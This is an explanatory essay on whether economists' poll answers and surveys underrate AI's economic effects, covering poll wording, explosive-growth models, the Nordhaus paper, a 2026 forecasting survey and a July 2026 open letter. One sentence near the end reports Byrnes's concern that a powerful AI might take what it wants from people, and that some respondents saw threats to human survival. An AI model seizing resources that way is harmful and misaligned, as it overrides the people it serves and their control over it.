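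The panel has voted on a statement with a number before. Its first statement, in September 2011, was that new Federal Reserve policies would raise GDP growth by at least one percentage point, and no panelist agreed. Van Gunten and colleagues point out that several panelists did expect a smaller effect. A single threshold can miss such expectations, but it means that all panelists vote on the same claim.

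### An increase compared with what?

John Vickers of Oxford agreed with the 2023 growth statement, assuming that "increase" meant relative to a world without AI. Jan Eeckhout of Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona also agreed. He was sure that growth would be higher than without AI, but thought it was uncertain whether it would be higher than in past decades.

Suppose growth averaged 2% a year in the past, and would be 1% without AI and 1.5% with it. On Vickers's reading, AI then raises growth by half a percentage point, even though growth is lower than in the past. Bloom, who strongly disagreed in the Clark Center's European poll, seems to have been comparing with the past. He commented that growth had slowed since the 1950s despite many amazing innovations. He and Vickers may have disagreed less about AI than their votes suggest.

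It is also unclear whether panelists are voting on AI as it is now or as they expect it to become. In May 2026 Acemoglu told the Clark Center that he took "use of AI" to mean current design and deployment practices. He thought a more "pro-worker" approach would avoid the effects on unemployment, but that companies were not pursuing it. A panelist who expects the technology or its uses to change a lot within ten years would be interpreting the question differently.

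The statement on high-skilled earnings is also ambiguous. It covers harm to "substantial numbers" of workers, so it could be true even if more workers gained. Robert Shimer expected some to lose and others to gain. In 2023, Kashyap was sure that some would lose but found the net effect, including new options, harder to judge. The wording doesn't require a judgment about the net effect, so economists who made one may have answered a harder question than the one they were asked. Aaron Edlin wondered what "high skill" meant, since people with enough skill might be immune.

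### Unemployment and the fixed-training premise

Elias Papaioannou of London Business School told the Clark Center in late 2025 that he was unsure about unemployment but firmly believed labor force participation would fall. Erik Hurst and James Stock were less sure about participation. Pol Antras of Harvard couldn't say whether the result would be more job changes, more unemployment or lower participation.

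José Scheinkman raised another problem in 2026, when the statement covered all advanced countries. He expected unemployment to rise where wages are rigid, and wages to stagnate or fall elsewhere. A panelist with that view has to give one answer for both groups of countries. Iván Werning of MIT thought unemployment was more likely where displaced workers receive generous unemployment benefits, which also differ between countries. A statement about the share of adults with a job would reflect both unemployment and people leaving the labor force, but not lower wages.

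The 2017 statement asked economists to assume that training stayed fixed. Thaler told the Clark Center that he didn't understand this premise: "We create tools but no one learns how to use them?" Many economists answered even though they found the premise unrealistic, so their answers are poor evidence of what the panel expected to happen.

### Testing the panel

It is hard to go back to old statements and check which panelists were right, because the statements are about causes. If unemployment in advanced countries is much higher in 2036, economists will still argue about how much of the rise AI caused, since they can't observe the same ten years without it. If unemployment hasn't risen by then, the result will be easier to interpret, and the panelists who disagreed were probably right. On Vickers's reading, slow growth wouldn't show the same thing, because growth might have been even slower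 without AI.

Another option is to ask economists in ten years whether the panel's answers look right. The panelists could take part, but they would be judging their own answers, so it would be better to include outsiders as well. This would at least make use of what economists learn in the meantime.

A prediction market on each new statement would give a forecast to compare with the votes before the outcome was known. But to settle the bets, the organizers would have to replace "substantial" with a number and choose an observable outcome.

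## Whether the answers show that economists underrate explosive growth

People who expect AI to transform the economy often complain that economists treat it as one more technology, like electricity or the internet. In their view, few economists have thought through what would happen if machines could replace human workers altogether, including the researchers who invent better machines. Growth might then become explosive, meaning many times faster than today's. If the complaint is right, the panel gave mild answers on growth because its members hadn't considered this possibility, and those answers deserve little weight.

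### The charge

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes this complaint in *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean chips, software and robots that can do what ambitious adults do, such as founding companies and doing research. Economists divide the inputs to production into labor and capital. Byrnes thinks they classify AGI as capital, like injection-molding machines, although it would behave more like labor.

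Byrnes also thinks economists are too quick to assume that every market settles at some price. They teach that a growing population doesn't run out of work, because there are always more things worth doing, and that products get cheaper as companies make more of them. He argues that both principles would apply to AGI, so making more of it would lower its cost without using up the demand for it. He cites humanity as a precedent, since it grew from a few thousand people to eight billion through a similar feedback loop, and machines could copy themselves much faster than people can raise children.

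### How growth could explode, and what might stop it

In an ordinary economy, there are too few people to operate many extra machines. If capital earns a third of income, as economists commonly assume, doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only about 26%.

That limit disappears if machines do all the work. Output is then

$$Y = A \cdot K$$

where *K* is the value of the machines and *A* is the output that each dollar of machines produces in a year. Doubling the machines now doubles output. Suppose *A* is 0.5, the owners reinvest 40% of output, and 5% of the machines wear out each year. The stock of machines, and output with it, grows by 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 15% a year. Reinvested output has in effect added workers.

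Growth of 15% is fast but steady. Growth accelerates if the machines also do research that raises *A*. Once *A* reaches 1, the same rate of reinvestment gives growth of 35%, which allows still more machines and research.

Small differences in growth rates matter a lot over time, but explosive growth would raise output far more. Over ten years, growth of 2.5% a year multiplies output by 1.28, growth of 3.5% multiplies it by 1.41, and growth of 30% multiplies it by about 13.8.

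The standard reply is that tasks depend on each other, so the slowest one limits total output. Suppose every product takes one hour of work that AI can do and one hour that it can't. If AI did its part instantly and for free, and all the displaced workers moved to the other part, output would double. Spread over a decade, that is about 7% of extra growth a year, which then stops. If AI could do nine-tenths of the work, output could rise to at most ten times its original level. Growth can continue indefinitely only if AI can eventually do every essential task.

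A commenter on Byrnes's post made a version of this argument, expecting scarce resources to hold back very fast growth. Byrnes answered that people or AGIs would find ways around any scarce component, since human brains show that sugar, water and oxygen are enough to build a thinking machine. The commenter agreed that such problems could be solved but questioned how quickly, because electricity and chips might be hard to scale up and switching to a different kind of computation could involve many sequential steps. A shortage that took 15 years to design around would only delay explosive growth, but a panelist who expected that delay could still correctly reject a poll statement about the next ten years.

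### What the votes leave open

None of the Clark Center's statements on AI describes machines that replace human labor in general. The Clark Center also puts no number on "substantial", so an economist who expects half a percentage point of extra growth and one who expects thirty points could both answer "agree". "Strongly agree" doesn't distinguish them either, because it can express certainty about a small effect.

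The format also hides small chances of huge effects. An economist might see a one in ten chance of 30 extra percentage points of growth and a nine in ten chance of none. On average she expects three extra points, several times what most of her colleagues would call substantial. She would still probably vote "disagree", because the most likely outcome is no effect.

Byrnes doesn't think GDP is a good measure of how much AI changes the world. If a new technology is cheap and regulation keeps other sectors expensive, it might hardly show up in GDP. One commenter replied that a technology able to transform many industries would have to show up. But anyone who shares Byrnes's view could expect AI to transform the world and still disagree, when polled, that income growth will rise.

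The panelists' comments give the charge some support. Richard Thaler compared AI with the internet and smartphones, Barry Eichengreen compared it with earlier general-purpose technologies, and Daron Acemoglu took "use of AI" to mean current practice. These are the habits of thought Byrnes describes. But the Clark Center encouraged them by asking panelists to compare AI with the internet, and a panelist who discusses only ordinary AI when asked about it may still have thought about AGI at length.

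William Nordhaus, the only American to disagree with the 2023 growth statement, had clearly considered explosive growth. His paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, written years earlier, builds a model in which computing and AI make growth accelerate sharply, then looks for signs of this in economic data.

According to *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the model's main assumptions are that the number of workers stays constant, technology makes capital 10% more effective each year, and capital can replace labor fairly easily. Capital then takes a growing share of income, and growth speeds up even though the pace of innovation never changes. In the long run, the economy behaves more and more like *Y = A·K*.

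Nordhaus derived six predictions from the model, and the data contradicted four of them. According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, the model predicted that productivity growth would be speeding up, but it was slowing. Another prediction was that capital's share of income would approach 100%. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity wouldn't come before 2100.

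His tests are better at showing that explosive growth hasn't begun than at ruling it out in the future. The final version of the paper came out in 2021, before companies were using today's AI systems, and a technology that few people use doesn't show up in national statistics. But the panel's firmest American skeptic had built a model of explosive growth, so economists can't have overlooked the idea altogether.

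### A survey that asked for numbers

The 2026 survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* comes much closer to testing the charge, because respondents read a description of very capable AI and predicted what would follow. Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Otto Kuusela of the Forecasting Research Institute and 13 co-authors ran it between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average.

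Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of the jobs that take a person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. AI researchers finish years of work in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

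On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14%. The superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6% and the public gave it 18.1%. Everyone then forecast US growth, both overall and under each scenario. The table gives each group's median forecast of average annual growth.

| Group | 2045–2049, all things considered | 2025–2029, rapid progress | 2045–2049, rapid progress | Typical 10th to 90th percentile, 2045–2049, rapid progress |
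|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

No group's forecast came close to 30%. Besides the drop in labor force participation to 55%, the economists expected workers' share of output to fall from about 55% to 45% by 2050 under rapid progress. That would be a big loss for workers, but in a *Y = A·K* economy their share would approach zero.

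These economists had read a description of AI that could outdo people at most tasks, so unfamiliarity with the idea can't explain their low forecasts. But that makes it harder to dismiss the charge that they underestimate how much such AI would increase growth. Their forecasts imply that by 2050 the economy would be about 25% larger under rapid progress than on the course they expect, which already includes some AI. In a simple model where the slowest tasks limit output, making a fifth of all work free would produce a 25% gain. A machine that can do most work should be able to achieve far more than that, unless people are very slow to use it or something else holds the economy back.

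The economists expected both. Their most common reason was slow and uneven adoption, and they pointed to the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to affect productivity. They also mentioned trade wars, climate change, an aging population, falling immigration, and shortages of energy, chips and data centers. Some thought rapid progress could itself reduce growth by driving large numbers of people out of the workforce, causing social unrest or even threatening human survival. Byrnes's most serious complaint is that economists expect mutually beneficial trade and forget that a more powerful AI might take what it wants instead, but some respondents raised such dangers unprompted.

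Adoption is the weakest of these reasons if AI can also carry it out. People had to redesign factories to use electricity, but the AI in the rapid scenario could presumably redesign them to use AI. Energy and construction are more convincing limits, at least for the first decade, because power plants take time to build no matter how good the designer is.

The forecasts may also be too low because the survey displayed historical data prominently beside the questions. The researchers suggest that respondents may have stuck too closely to these data, which could have lowered every group's forecasts, including the AI experts'. Hiding the data from a random half of the respondents would show how much they affected the forecasts.

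The survey doesn't show how the Clark Center's panelists would answer the same questions. The researchers invited the whole US panel in a group of well-known economists that also included Nobel laureates, but only two people from that group were in the final sample. The economists who took part were younger, more often European and less cited than those invited, although reweighting for experience and location made little difference to the results.

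The researchers cite the Clark Center's late-2025 poll as showing that most economists were uncertain about the size of AI's effect but agreed on its direction. The votes don't quite support that, because just under half of the weighted US vote was "uncertain" and no statement covered direction separately. The description is probably still true, since many panelists' comments suggest that they expected at least some gain.

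### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, collected 14 published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. Twelve are below three percentage points, and the other two are 18 and 30. (The two large figures seem to be total growth rates rather than additions.)

Much of the gap between the estimates comes from different assumptions about AI. Acemoglu got the lowest, 0.07 points a year, by assuming that companies will profitably automate only 4.6% of all tasks within ten years and save 27% of the labor cost on each. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh got growth of about 18% by assuming that AI can do every task within 20 years. The highest figure, 30%, comes from a model built by the research organization Epoch AI, but one of the model's creators, Ege Erdil, doesn't expect that rate in the US within ten years.

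Tom Cunningham, an economist at the AI evaluation organization METR, concluded, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* quotes that line but reaches the opposite conclusion. The researchers attributed 16% of the spread in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 to differences between economists who were assuming the same scenario, and only 0.3% to differences over how likely the scenarios were. Nearly all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty.

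The 0.3% is less informative than it looks, because disagreement about AI hardly mattered in a sample where nearly everyone expected AI to have modest effects. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds only about one percentage point to growth, moving from 6.7% to 20% raises the overall forecast by little more than a tenth of a point. For someone who thinks rapid progress means growth of 30%, the same change in odds would raise it by more than three and a half points.

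The researchers also acknowledge that two people can picture different machines when they read the same label. But the survey shows that economists can agree on a description of AI and still disagree about growth. Cunningham's conclusion fits the published models better, since those rest on very different assumptions about what AI will do.

Byrnes's readers had much the same argument. One commenter thought economists ignore AGI because they don't expect machines to have such abilities, and another said that doubts about superintelligence in the next decade are common across academia. But a professor of economics said the post's description fit some colleagues. Byrnes replied that he objects to economists who never consider AGI, not to those who have considered it and don't expect it soon. Either kind of economist could vote "uncertain," and only a question that mentions AGI would distinguish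 them.

### The July 2026 letter

On July 13, 2026, many economists signed a much stronger claim than anything the panel has voted on. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced an open letter warning that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. Cunningham and Korinek helped organize the letter. More than 200 people had signed at its release, including 16 Nobel laureates, and two days later Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) put the number at almost 2,000. Some signers were computer scientists and technology executives rather than economists, as Newsday noted.

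At least one Clark Center panelist, Acemoglu, signed. The Clark Center's *Panelists* lists him as active, and he is the only current member among the signers whom Axios and the organizers named. David Autor probably signed too. According to the Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026), the co-directors of that MIT center signed, and Autor has been one of them, along with Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. Other panelists may well be among the later signers.

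The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can't see where AI is taking the economy* presented Acemoglu's and Johnson's signatures as evidence that skeptics were changing their minds. But Acemoglu told the organizers that he wanted to redirect AI so that it benefits workers, which he had already been arguing for. He can sign a letter about what AI "could" do without raising his forecast of what it will do.

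John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution, another active panelist, ridiculed the letter. He accepted that AI might have big effects but objected to policymakers steering it "before they have any idea what they're doing". Acemoglu signed and Cochrane refused mainly because they disagree about policy, so we can't infer from either choice how much growth they expect.

The Clark Center's latest poll on AI appears to date from May 2026, two months before the letter and several months before AI systems proved several famous mathematical conjectures in the autumn. Those proofs are evidence that machines can do original research, which is the step that makes growth accelerate in the simple model. They are weaker evidence about bottlenecks, because proving a conjecture doesn't require a laboratory, factory or building permit.

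Even so, a new poll might not produce very different results. In February 2026, a separate panel of experts considered rapid AI progress more likely than Karger and Kuusela's sample had, but made almost the same economic forecasts.
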